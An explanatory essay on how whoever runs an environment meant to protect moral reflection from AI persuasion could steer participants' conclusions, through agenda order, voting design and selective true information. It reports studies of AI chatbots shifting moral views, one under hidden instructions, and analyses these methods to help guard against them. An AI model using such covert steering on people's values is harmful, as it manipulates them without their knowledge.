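# Administrator capture of environments built to protect moral reflection

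## What is a protected reflection environment, and when does running it become steering it?

A reflection environment is a setting in which people think and talk about what they value while protected from outside persuasion, above all by AI. This protection, called insulation, limits what and who can reach the participants from outside. An administrator runs the environment and could be a person, a public body, a company or an AI system. The administrator would normally work for a commissioner, the body that orders or funds the environment and receives its conclusions. Nobody has yet built a full reflection environment. The idea comes from writers on AI and the long-term future who expect machine persuasion to become so strong that people can no longer work out their values without such protection. Its obvious weakness is that whoever chooses the questions, participants, information and wording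 inside the environment can also influence the conclusions.

### Why anyone proposes such a thing

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), distinguishes deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking to others and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. Because competition favours whatever wins, it pushes people to adopt the ideologies that spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, whether or not they would endorse either on reflection. Christiano expects AI to speed up competition over the next century and fears that this will distort deliberation.

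Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, would each hand the competing over to an AI system that makes money and keeps its owner safe and shielded from the effects of the competition. Alice and Bob would deliberate at their own pace and, once they had a clearer sense of what they want, tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gathered. If this works, the competition has little effect on what either of them concludes. The rivals could instead agree to stop competing while they deliberate, but that would mean halting a good deal of economic development as well as any fighting, and Christiano doubts that people could agree to it in time. His proposal assumes that AI reliably works for its owner, since a misaligned system would be another strong competitor.

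Christiano admits that persuasion undermines this division. People need each other's arguments and experience to deliberate at all, and contact with others helps keep them sane. But conversation also lets Alice filter what she tells Bob, mislead him or play on his fears. A barrier that stops manipulation will therefore also stop some good arguments, and someone has to decide which is which. Christiano offers only partial remedies, such as letting groups split up and reconvene later. Wei Dai, who often exchanges ideas with him, doubts that people would deliberate well at all without the discipline of competition.

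The "long reflection" is the same hope on a much larger scale. In passages quoted in *What is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach a state where the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, and only then set about achieving its potential. In interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), his colleague William MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, with AI systems supplying arguments and people making the judgements. He left open how to structure this. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry lists other proposed lengths, from centuries to millions of years. It also gives the main criticism, that getting the risk of catastrophe that low would itself require irreversible decisions about matters such as space settlement and global governance,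 which the reflection is supposed to consider first.

### How strong machine persuasion is now

The case for insulation relies on a factual claim about AI for which there is now decent evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, each participant rated a British policy stance on a 100-point scale, chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated the stance again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues themselves and each done about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems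 moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

Most of the AI systems' persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They replied with 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. People changed their views more in conversations with more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

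In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Since a single conversation has little lasting effect, the argument for insulation has to rest on people talking to persuasive systems regularly for years, and the researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Their participants were also paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers, which is some way from a person's deepest values. The evidence is enough to take the worry seriously, but it falls well short of showing that people need a sealed environment. Given the finding on speed, a limit on how fast AI may talk might provide part of the protection with less restriction.

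### What an administrator does

The job consists of seven tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Admit people. The administrator decides who takes part, or designs the lottery that decides.
2. Set the questions, including which answers are on the table and what comes first.
3. Supply information. This means choosing experts, writing or approving the briefing papers, and ruling on what may pass through the insulation.
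4. Lead the discussion, either directly or through facilitators, the people or AI systems that chair each group.
5. Keep the records. If a summary drops a minority view on Monday, the group may well have forgotten it by Friday.
6. Declare the end. Suppose a group's majority swings at random from week to week. An administrator who may stop after any of five weekly votes will get the majority it wants about 97% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the long reflection, worries about the opposite failure: if ending the process takes a strong consensus, a small group could veto the ending forever.
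7. Pass on the result. The commissioner acts on the administrator's account of what the participants concluded, and few commissioners will read the transcripts.

An administrator cannot avoid these choices by being modest. Some question has to come first and some expert has to speak last.

Ordinary institutions make similar choices all the time without much alarm, because they have rivals. If a newspaper leaves out an awkward fact, its readers may pick the fact up from a competitor. Insulation keeps out the hostile persuader and, along with him, the journalist, the rival expert and the old friend who remarks that you have started talking strangely. Some made-up numbers give a feel for the loss. Suppose each of twenty outside voices has a one-in-ten chance, independently, of catching a particular omission. The chance that all twenty miss it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If only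 two voices get through, it is 81%. (Real commentators copy one another, so the first figure flatters the open world somewhat.)

Participants may not be able to catch the bias themselves. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the persuader. In an insulated environment, that role falls to the administrator. People who deliberate together for weeks may do better than people in a quarter-hour chat, since they can compare notes. But they can compare only the information that reached them, which would not show that an expert had been left out.

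Christiano also worries that shielding people from competition would remove a sanity check, since communities with badly broken habits of thought currently tend to lose out to others. He still favours decoupling on balance, but accepts that no version of it would be politically neutral. Limits on persuasion hurt people who have money for advertising or whose positions sound best in a shouting match, so the choice of how strict to make those limits favours some people over others.

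### Two kinds of capture

The political science concept of capture covers only some of the ways a reflection environment can end up serving the wrong people. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as the processes by which powerful factions intentionally influence public policy to the detriment of the general public. Samuel Bagg brought this definition into the study of deliberative democracy, and Nino Junius has applied it to a permanent citizens' assembly in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. Capture in this sense requires three parties: the public, the officials who are supposed to serve it, and a faction that influences those officials through bribes, favours, threats or personal connections. In a reflection environment, this would be outside capture, as when a company pays the administrator to keep a hostile scientist off the list of experts.

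In administrator capture, the environment comes to serve the views or interests of whoever runs it. This needs no third party, and nobody has to intend it. The distinction from capture by a third party matters in practice because a defence against one can make the other easier. Secret membership lists and a ban on outside contact make bribery harder, but they also make it harder for anyone to notice that the administrator is biasing the process.

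Deliberate steering is the easier kind to picture. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push high ratings down and low ratings up, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. Where the first chatbot argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. The sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the comparison that includes strictness. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people are asked again, which is the direction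 the chatbot was pushing, so drift could explain some of the change. The team reports extra checks that rule this out. The control scenarios alone could not have done so, because their ratings started at an average of 5.4, too near the middle to show the same drift.

Steering can also be unintended. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, recruited 200 American adults to write advice on other people's real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the present one. For one dilemma, 150 of them first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was told to act as a neutral "thinking partner". Its instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text on the same dilemma. Immediately afterwards, people who had chatted with any of the three models gave more weight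 to personal as against social concerns than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, mostly because they rated achievement and power higher. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. The chats also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain part of the initial difference.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reveal the steering in either experiment. Teng's participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Rahman's participants' ratings of the AI did not predict who had shifted. High scores on a satisfaction survey at the end are therefore very little evidence that an administrator did not steer participants.

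### Measuring steering power

Carpenter and Moss warn against diagnosing capture by looking at who gained from a policy, since policies so often have effects that nobody planned. The same caution applies to a reflection environment. A conclusion that delights the administrator may simply be what the participants think. What matters is whether they would have reached it under an administrator with the opposite preference, and that gives a definition:

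steering power = P(view endorsed | administrator favours it) − P(view endorsed | administrator opposes it)

The participants in both cases must be the same people or be drawn at random from the same pool. Suppose groups endorse some view 70% of the time under administrators who favour it and 45% of the time under administrators who oppose it. Steering power is then 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. Loosely speaking, in a quarter of cases the outcome depends on who is in charge. A value of zero would mean that the administrator's preference makes no difference, and a negative value would mean that participants react against the administrator's preference.

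A single environment produces one outcome under one administrator, so nobody can estimate the 0.25 gap from it. By the usual sample-size formula, a researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting that gap would need close to sixty groups under each kind of administrator, all working on the same question. Even then, the gap alone would not show how much each administrator steered the groups. If groups with no administrator would have endorsed the view 60% of the time, the favourable administrator added ten points and the hostile one took away fifteen. If they would have endorsed it 45% of the time, all of the steering came from the favourable administrator.

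The worst gap in the measure is that it misses any bias all the candidate administrators share, because it only compares them with one another. Suppose every body able to run a reflection environment assumes that individual choice matters more than tradition, and groups under any of them endorse this view nine times in ten. Replacing one administrator with another would not change that rate, so measured steering power would be zero, even though a group left to itself might have split evenly.

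Rahman and colleagues provide a small real case. The largest difference between any two of the three models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, was 0.145 scale points, too small to distinguish from zero in their study. Yet each model moved people by at least twice that much relative to a control group that had no conversation. Someone who compared only the three models as possible facilitators would have missed this shift. The comparison with the control group would itself miss any slant common to the chats and the control text, because the researchers built that text from the same three models' outputs.

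No one has measured steering power in a reflection environment, because no such environment exists. The evidence on administrators comes from analogues: juries, papal conclaves, laboratory experiments, consultations run by AI companies, and mini-publics, which are groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate on a public question. These analogues differ from a reflection environment in ways that matter. Members of a citizens' assembly, a kind of mini-public, mostly go home between sessions and read what they like, so they are only weakly insulated from outside influence. Jurors settle the facts of one case and do not revise their values. Chat experiments last minutes. Such evidence can show that a way of steering exists and how it works, but the effect could be much larger or smaller among people who spend months behind a barrier.

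### When is it legitimate to shape what people hear?

High steering power does not by itself show that an administrator has done something wrong. If participants hold a view because of a factual mistake, and one administrator corrects the mistake while another leaves it alone, the outcomes should differ. Insulation also shapes what people hear, and its advocates think it is justified. So we need some test to distinguish acceptable shaping from unacceptable shaping.

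Philosophers discuss this problem as epistemic paternalism, which means restricting the information people receive for the sake of their own knowledge and understanding. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991, using the law of evidence as a leading example. A judge may keep evidence of a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury, even if it is true and somewhat relevant, because jurors tend to give such evidence too much weight and would reach the wrong verdict more often if they heard it. Goldman thought that this sort of control can be right, depending on factors such as the controller's expertise and whether the audience has other channels of information. A reflection environment does badly on the second factor because its insulation is meant to close those other channels.

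Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book. On his account, a paternalist interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as she sees fit, without consulting her, in order to improve what she knows. He argues that overconfidence tends to make the people who most need a remedy for their biases think that others need it more, so they cannot be relied on to adopt it unprompted. But he puts the burden of proof on the paternalist, who needs good evidence that those affected will very probably benefit.

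Consulting participants helps justify only some of an administrator's choices. An adult who has read the rules and signed up for a barrier against AI persuasion has been consulted, so by Ahlstrom-Vij's definition the barrier does not treat her paternalistically. But her consent hardly extends to an unannounced decision about which three experts she will hear behind it.

The burden of proof is harder to meet. Courts can say what a mistake would be, because the defendant either did it or did not, so a rule of evidence that produces more wrong verdicts is a bad rule. With values there is no agreed answer to check against, so an administrator can easily substitute its own opinion and come to treat participants' agreement with it as a sign that they understand the issue better. An administrator can much more easily defend a restriction whose benefit does not depend on which conclusion is right,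 such as keeping out fabricated statistics, holding AI speakers to human speed, or giving each side equal time. A useful check is whether the administrator would impose the same restriction if it expected the participants to move away from its own view as a result. A restriction that passes this check adds nothing to the administrator's power to steer, but it may still carry a bias that every available administrator shares, which the administrator's good faith will not reveal.

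## How can control of the questions decide the answers?

An administrator can change what a group concludes without changing what anyone in it thinks, by controlling which questions and options the group considers and in what order. This power is called agenda control. The clearest examples come from the mathematics of voting, where everyone's opinions are held fixed, so only the agenda can explain a different result.

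### Why the last option can always win

Suppose thirty participants must decide which of three principles should come first when the principles conflict: A, preventing suffering; B, respecting people's own choices; or C, keeping faith with earlier generations. Ten participants rank them A, B, C from best to worst. Another ten rank them B, C, A, and the last ten rank them C, A, B. Twenty of the thirty then prefer A to B, twenty prefer B to C, and twenty prefer C to A. Every principle loses to another by two to one, which is called a voting cycle.

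If the group votes on two principles and then puts the winner against the remaining one, there are three possible orders:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The principle introduced last wins every time. An administrator who favours C and knows the rankings introduces C last, while one who opposes C introduces it at the start. C's chance of winning is 1 under the first administrator and 0 under the second, so steering power is 1, the highest possible value.

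The order of the votes would still decide the winner if people voted strategically. Suppose everyone knows that A will meet B and the winner will meet C. The ten people whose favourite is A can see that A would lose to C in the second vote, so they vote for B in the first, and B goes on to beat C. B now wins instead of C, but the administrator can still get C by choosing a different order. People who have come to work out what they value will probably vote for what they believe anyway.

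Cycles don't have to be common for this to matter. If a large group of people ranked three options at random, there would be about a 9% chance that no option beat both of the others. That chance rises to about 25% with five options and about 49% with ten. Real opinions are not random, but an administrator who can add options to the list has some influence over how likely a cycle is.

### McKelvey's theorem

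Many moral questions involve several matters of degree at once. On a chart, one axis might show how much weight animals' interests deserve and the other how much weight people not yet born deserve. Each participant has a favourite point on the chart and prefers proposals closer to it. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that with two or more such dimensions, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other unless some point can withstand every challenger. For a point to do so, every line that divides the participants' favourites evenly must pass through it, and opinion is almost never that well balanced.

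In a small example of the chain, Ana, Ben and Chloe have their favourite proposals at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides 10 units long, and the starting proposal is at the centre. The administrator puts three new proposals to the vote, each against the previous winner. The table gives each person's distance from the winner of each vote.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
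| Start | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | |
| After vote 1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 | Ana and Ben |
| After vote 2 | 15.1 | 5.6 | 11.4 | Ben and Chloe |
| After vote 3 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 11.3 | Ana and Chloe |

At each vote two people gain a little and the third loses a lot. After three votes, each is about two to four times as far from what they want as at the start. They would vote unanimously to go back, so the administrator must prevent that vote. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) later extended the theorem to much more general preferences and showed that an agenda can still lead a group to an option that everyone likes less than some alternative.

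The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but only under demanding conditions. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains that the person setting the agenda must know everyone's preferences and be free to propose as many options as the plan needs, however different from one another. Voters must vote sincerely and respond to tiny differences. The example depends heavily on that last condition. No proposal can bring two of the three people more than 0.8 units closer than the middle does, so if they refused to switch for a gain of less than one unit, the starting proposal would survive every challenge.

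Feld and colleagues also prove that majority voting pulls towards the centre of opinion. When the lines that divide opinion evenly all pass close to one point, moving a group far from that point takes a long agenda, or one that swings back and forth across the chart, which people would presumably notice. Normal parliamentary procedure also helps, because the existing position enters the last vote, so nothing can win unless a majority prefers it to the existing position. Under that rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe would have rejected the third proposal.

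A reflection environment would lack some of these protections. An administrator with months of transcripts would know the participants' preferences far better than most committee chairs know their members'. And there may be no existing position to put last, because the participants have come to find out what they think.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

An administrator can also decide whether a group votes on the steps of an argument or on its conclusion. Consider the argument that these beings can suffer, and beings that can suffer must not be owned, so these beings must not be owned. Suppose three people have no other reason to object to owning the beings, and they judge the argument as follows.

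| | These beings can suffer | Beings that can suffer must not be owned | These beings must not be owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ella | Yes | No | No |
| Femi | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. If the administrator holds a vote on the premises first, both pass by two to one and the conclusion follows, so the group declares that nobody may own these beings. If the administrator asks about the conclusion first, the group rejects it by two to one. An administrator can exploit this problem, called the discursive dilemma, without anyone lying or misreporting a vote.

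Large groups have the same problem. Suppose 60% of a large group accept each premise, and people's views on one are unrelated to their views on the other. Then only 36% accept both, and the two procedures give opposite answers. This happens whenever support for each premise is above 50% but below about 71%. Longer arguments make the problem worse. If 75% accept each of three unrelated premises, all three pass comfortably, but only 42% accept the whole argument. An administrator who wants a yes therefore has a reason to break the case into many plausible steps.

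Neither procedure is clearly better. Voting on the premises gives the group a set of reasons it can defend, while voting on the conclusion follows what most people think should happen. The administrator can avoid choosing between them by asking participants to vote on both the premises and the conclusion. If the results conflict, participants can see this and return to the argument.

### Agenda control in real committees

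In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that in some circumstances one can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, though they did not yet know how wide a range of circumstances this covered. They came to the subject as members of a large flying club that was going to meet once to choose, by majority vote, the size and make-up of its fleet. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda.

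No meeting can compare several hundred fleets two at a time, so somebody has to break the decision into smaller questions. That gives this agenda-setter power even when one option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. For example, 100 people might be deciding whether to ban, restrict or permit a practice. Forty prefer a ban, then restriction, then permission. Thirty-five prefer restriction, then permission, then a ban. Twenty-five prefer permission, then restriction, then a ban. Restriction would beat a ban by 60 to 40 and permission by 75 to 25.

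Suppose the administrator opens by asking whether the group wants a clear rule or a halfway measure. If people vote for the side that contains their favourite, 65 choose a clear rule and restriction is eliminated. Permission then beats a ban by 60 to 40, and the group gets the first choice of only a quarter of its members. If the administrator had begun by asking whether to have a ban at all, restriction would have won.

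A follow-up chapter, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), limits how far the experimental findings apply. It describes the agenda's effect as clearly established where committee members can hardly talk to one another. People in a reflection environment would talk for weeks, and somebody would probably object to the question about halfway measures. But they can object only if they can compare notes, which depends partly on how the administrator groups them.

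People with agenda control seem to use it. In Fischbacher and Schudy's laboratory experiment, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals one at a time, and chairs who could set the order did so in their own favour. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

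### What the agenda did to Climate Assembly UK

Climate Assembly UK, which met over six weekends in 2020, is a useful case because researchers followed it closely and nobody accuses it of deliberate manipulation. Six House of Commons committees commissioned it and asked 108 randomly selected people how the UK should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament had already legislated for that target, so the assembly was not asked whether to adopt it. The committees also gave the organisers, a public participation charity called Involve, a list of topics to cover and a list of topics to drop if time ran short, which included freight transport and direct industrial emissions.

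That was far too much for everyone to cover in the time, so the organisers randomly split the members into three groups, each with its own topics. Members could not change groups, and on some recommendations only the group concerned voted. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021), in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, surveyed the members each weekend, interviewed 28 of them, and observed the sessions. After the first weekend, when the whole assembly had chosen general principles, 77% said they had influenced the decisions strongly or quite a lot. After the third weekend, which they spent in separate groups, 29% said so.

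Over the same period, members' average agreement with the decisions hardly changed. It went from 2.07 to 2.13 on a five-point scale where 1 was the strongest agreement, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So most members kept endorsing decisions they felt they had done little to shape.

Elstub and colleagues blame trying to cover so broad a subject in so little time, and particularly splitting the assembly. Their figures suggest that the split was not the only cause. In the later online sessions, all members heard the presentations together, yet only 33% felt they had much influence. Moving online could itself have lowered that figure. Another possible cause is that members chose broad principles in the first weekend but by the third were voting on options that experts had prepared. On consumer goods, for example, the experts offered three "future scenarios", one emphasising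 efficiency, one repair and sharing, and one using less. One member refused to take part in the first vote on such options because "I didn't own what was being asked of me."

The split also gave the results less influence outside the assembly. Civil servants told the researchers that it was hard to impress a minister with a recommendation on which only 36 or 37 people had voted. Members deciding about travel also did not know what others were deciding about shopping, though the two affect each other. A reflection environment would have the same problem if one group decided how much weight animals deserve while another decided what people may eat.

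None of this proves that a different agenda would have produced different recommendations, since there was no second assembly to compare. More money might not have solved the problem. France's climate assembly had ten weekends and €5.4 million, compared with £560,000 for the British one, and it still split its members into groups.

### Open and narrow agendas

People who organise such assemblies disagree about how much of the agenda to fix in advance. *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* (2024) draws on interviews with 14 people who had commissioned, run, advised or studied them. Those who mainly want to help a willing government favour narrow agendas, because members then have time to understand each proposal and officials can use the results. Finland's assembly had the narrowest agenda and assessed 14 proposals written by the government. Those who think the government is the obstacle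 prefer open agendas, which let members challenge assumptions that officials share, though nobody in power may take up the resulting proposals.

Many of the interviewees also thought assemblies should concentrate on hard trade-offs. Without limits, assemblies tend to produce long wish lists that don't show what matters most or who should pay. Organisers of a German assembly on nutrition therefore limited it to nine proposals. These are practitioners' beliefs about what works, and most of the interviewees leaned towards helping governments, so the sample may make narrow agendas look better than they are.

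Half the case for narrowness does not apply to a reflection environment. If participants are working out what they value, a commissioner has no good reason to insist that their conclusions fit its current plans. The argument about time still holds, but it only supports covering fewer questions and does not settle who should pick them.

### Does deliberation solve the problem?

The best reply to all these voting puzzles is that people who talk to one another do not have random rankings. Discussion can lead them to arrange the options along the same line, say from strict to lenient, even if they still disagree about which point is best. Each person then has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and if everyone's are single-peaked along the same line, majority cycles cannot occur.

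Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens read briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts. For each issue, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. With three options, that share cannot fall below two-thirds, which is its value in the cycle of A, B and C above. The share tended to rise after deliberation, more so on issues that people had thought about less beforehand. People did not generally come to agree more about the answer itself.

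This is encouraging for a reflection environment, which would give people much longer to talk, but cycles could still occur. Suppose 49 people in a hundred rank three options A, B, C, another 49 rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The rankings of 98 people fit one line, but the majority preferences still form a cycle, because A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49.

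An administrator can remove the effect of voting order without relying on deliberation. It can ask everyone to rank all the options once, use those rankings to compare every pair, and publish the results. Ten options require 45 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. If there is a cycle, the administrator should report that the group has no overall favourite.

Neither remedy helps when the administrator decides which options exist. Suppose participants place their views on a scale from 0 to 100, the middle participant favours 50, and everyone prefers whichever option is nearest to their own view. The current rule is 10. The administrator likes 85, so it offers only a choice between 85 and 10. The middle participant is 35 points from 85 and 40 from 10, so she votes for 85, as does everyone above her, and 85 wins. An administrator who liked 15 could have got 15 by offering that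 against 10. The rankings are single-peaked and there is only one vote, so the result doesn't depend on cycles or voting order. Rankings were also single-peaked in the vote over a ban, with restriction in the middle.

### Letting participants add options

A single participant could have defeated the administrator in that last example by proposing 50, which would beat 10, 15 and 85. The right to add an option is therefore worth most where deliberation has worked and people see the issue along one line. Where there is a cycle, someone can always propose another option that beats the current winner, and the power passes to whoever closes the list. The right to reword matters as well, because the question about a clear rule or a halfway measure did its damage by bundling opposite answers together. (How wording changes opinions is a separate matter, which comes later.)

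Climate Assembly UK gave its members some control over the questions. They could record issues missing from the agenda on a board, and the assembly covered the topic of COVID-19 recovery and the path to net zero because members had suggested it. On the last day, members discussed, proposed and voted on final recommendations of their own. Members of Denmark's climate assembly helped to shape its agenda, and members of the German nutrition assembly chose which sub-themes to discuss. So ordinary participants can help set the questions, although by the last day there is little time left to investigate a new idea.

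Elstub and colleagues suggest starting earlier. The commissioner would set a broad remit, and members would choose priorities within it after the first weekend, once they knew something about the subject. Members might stray from what the commissioner wants to know, which is a serious drawback when a parliament needs advice on a bill but much less serious when the aim is to find out what people value. They might also spend much of their time arguing about the agenda, and a majority could vote to keep a minority's question off it. A rule that any tenth of the participants can put an option or a rewording to the vote would protect minorities without letting one person flood the list.

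Even then, participants can only propose what occurs to them, which depends on what they have heard. Some members of the British assembly asked why nobody had covered tidal and wave power, and facilitators often attributed such gaps to lack of time. One expert witness thought members should have been able to call additional speakers.

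## How can control over people and information decide the answers?

Access control is power over which people, experts and information enter the environment. An administrator can use it to change conclusions without lying, even when participants reason perfectly and know what the administrator wants.

### Steering with true information

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how control over information can decide the answers, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome to the judge. The paper's numbers carry over to a reflection environment. Suppose participants start out 30% confident that a principle is right and endorse it if their confidence reaches 50%. The administrator wants them to endorse it whether or not it is right,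 and commissions an inquiry that will find either "supports" or "undermines". The finding is always "supports" if the principle is right, and is still "supports" with probability 3/7 if the principle is wrong. The administrator publishes this design in advance and reports the finding honestly.

Imagine 100 such principles. Participants' 30% confidence means that they expect 30 of them to be right.

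| | "Supports" | "Undermines" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle is right | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Principle is wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

All 30 right principles get the finding "supports", and so do 30 of the 70 wrong ones (three-sevenths). Half of the 60 principles with that finding are right, so participants who hear it become exactly 50% confident and endorse the principle. Participants reject the other 40 principles, which are all wrong. The endorsement rate is therefore 60%, compared with zero without an inquiry and 30% with a perfect one.

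The administrator cannot do better than 3/7. If 40 of the wrong principles got "supports", only 30 of the 70 principles with that finding would be right. Participants' confidence would then reach 43%, and they would endorse nothing. In general, the highest possible endorsement rate is the starting confidence divided by the confidence needed to endorse, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A group that required 75% confidence would endorse at most 40% of the time.

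The inquiry does not help participants decide correctly, since they are right in 70 cases out of 100 and would have been right just as often by rejecting everything without an inquiry. An administrator who opposed the principle would commission nothing. Steering power in this example is therefore 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

A real inquiry of this kind might be a loose test. Suppose participants think insects deserve moral weight only if they feel pain. The administrator could fund a test that any animal capable of pain would pass, along with many that have only simple reflexes.

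### Which assumptions matter

The example assumes that the principle is right or wrong as a matter of fact and that everyone knows how often the inquiry errs. These assumptions fit the factual questions that values often depend on, such as whether insects feel pain, much better than they fit the values themselves.

It also assumes that participants understand the inquiry's design. If they wrongly believed the inquiry was perfect, the administrator could commission one that always found "supports" and get a 100% endorsement rate. The 60% ceiling holds only for people who reason correctly and share the administrator's starting beliefs. If their starting beliefs differ, the administrator may be able to get a higher rate. Alonso and Câmara prove in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016) that, under fairly broad conditions, a persuader can benefit from persuading people with different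 starting beliefs even when there would be no benefit if they shared the same beliefs.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who can hide findings but not fake them gets the same outcome as one who must report everything honestly, because a rational audience that knows an inquiry took place will be suspicious of silence.

The method depends on turning participants' confidence into a yes-or-no decision. In the example, participants end up 50% confident in 60 cases and 0% confident in 40, so their average confidence is still 30%. If participants reason correctly, no inquiry can be expected to shift that average. An administrator that had to report participants' confidence, rather than a count of endorsements, would therefore gain nothing from this method. But the problem would return if the commissioner acted whenever the reported confidence reached 50%.

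Outside information helps, but less if the administrator can plan for it. Suppose participants can ask an outsider who never objects to a right principle and catches a third of the wrong ones that got "supports". The outsider catches 10 of 30 wrong principles, which cuts endorsements from 60 to 50. An administrator who knows about the outsider can loosen the inquiry so that 45 wrong principles get "supports". The outsider then catches 15, and endorsements return to 60. In this example, a predictable check reduces endorsements only if it catches more than four in seven of the wrong principles, so checks that the administrator cannot anticipate are more useful.

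### What rivals change

A rival with the opposite aim can remove the administrator's advantage entirely. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, added a defence attorney to the prosecutor example and found that the judge then always learns the truth. In the reflection environment, the rival would commission a second inquiry into the 60 principles that got "supports" and show that 30 of them are wrong. The administrator cannot undo this, because both sides can only add information. Whenever participants remain unsure, one side gains by settling the matter, so participants end up endorsing only the 30 right principles.

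This result depends on rivals being able to investigate anything at no cost, and real budgets are less favourable to the idea. It also depends on the rivals having nothing they both want to hide. In another version of the trial, both attorneys want to keep terrorists from learning about interrogation methods, and if they care about this enough, neither reveals anything. Likewise, two rival research teams both funded by a reflection environment would have little reason to investigate whether it works.

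Laboratory evidence supports the basic idea. In Wu and Ye's experiment, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, lone persuaders used deliberately noisy tests and their audiences followed the results, much as the theory predicts. When two competing persuaders revealed information publicly, one after the other, they revealed more in total than a lone persuader did.

### Who speaks as an expert

In citizens' assemblies, much of the information comes from invited speakers, and whoever invites them has the same power as whoever designs an inquiry. Suppose three of ten qualified experts support a principle and seven oppose it. An administrator who invites only the three supporters has not misreported anything, and all three may be sincere. But participants who assume the speakers were chosen at random will be badly misled, because a random selection of three would include only supporters 1 time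 in 120.

The best measurement of how experts influence a discussion comes from the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose 99 members considered topics including abortion, ageing, climate change and the conduct of referendums. Three to five experts usually spoke, members discussed the talks privately at their tables, and each table then drew up questions for a public session. For *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, researchers transcribed over 380,000 spoken words, including 64 expert presentations and 24 question sessions. They used software to identify topics from words that tend to occur together, then checked whether the topics in a presentation came up again later.

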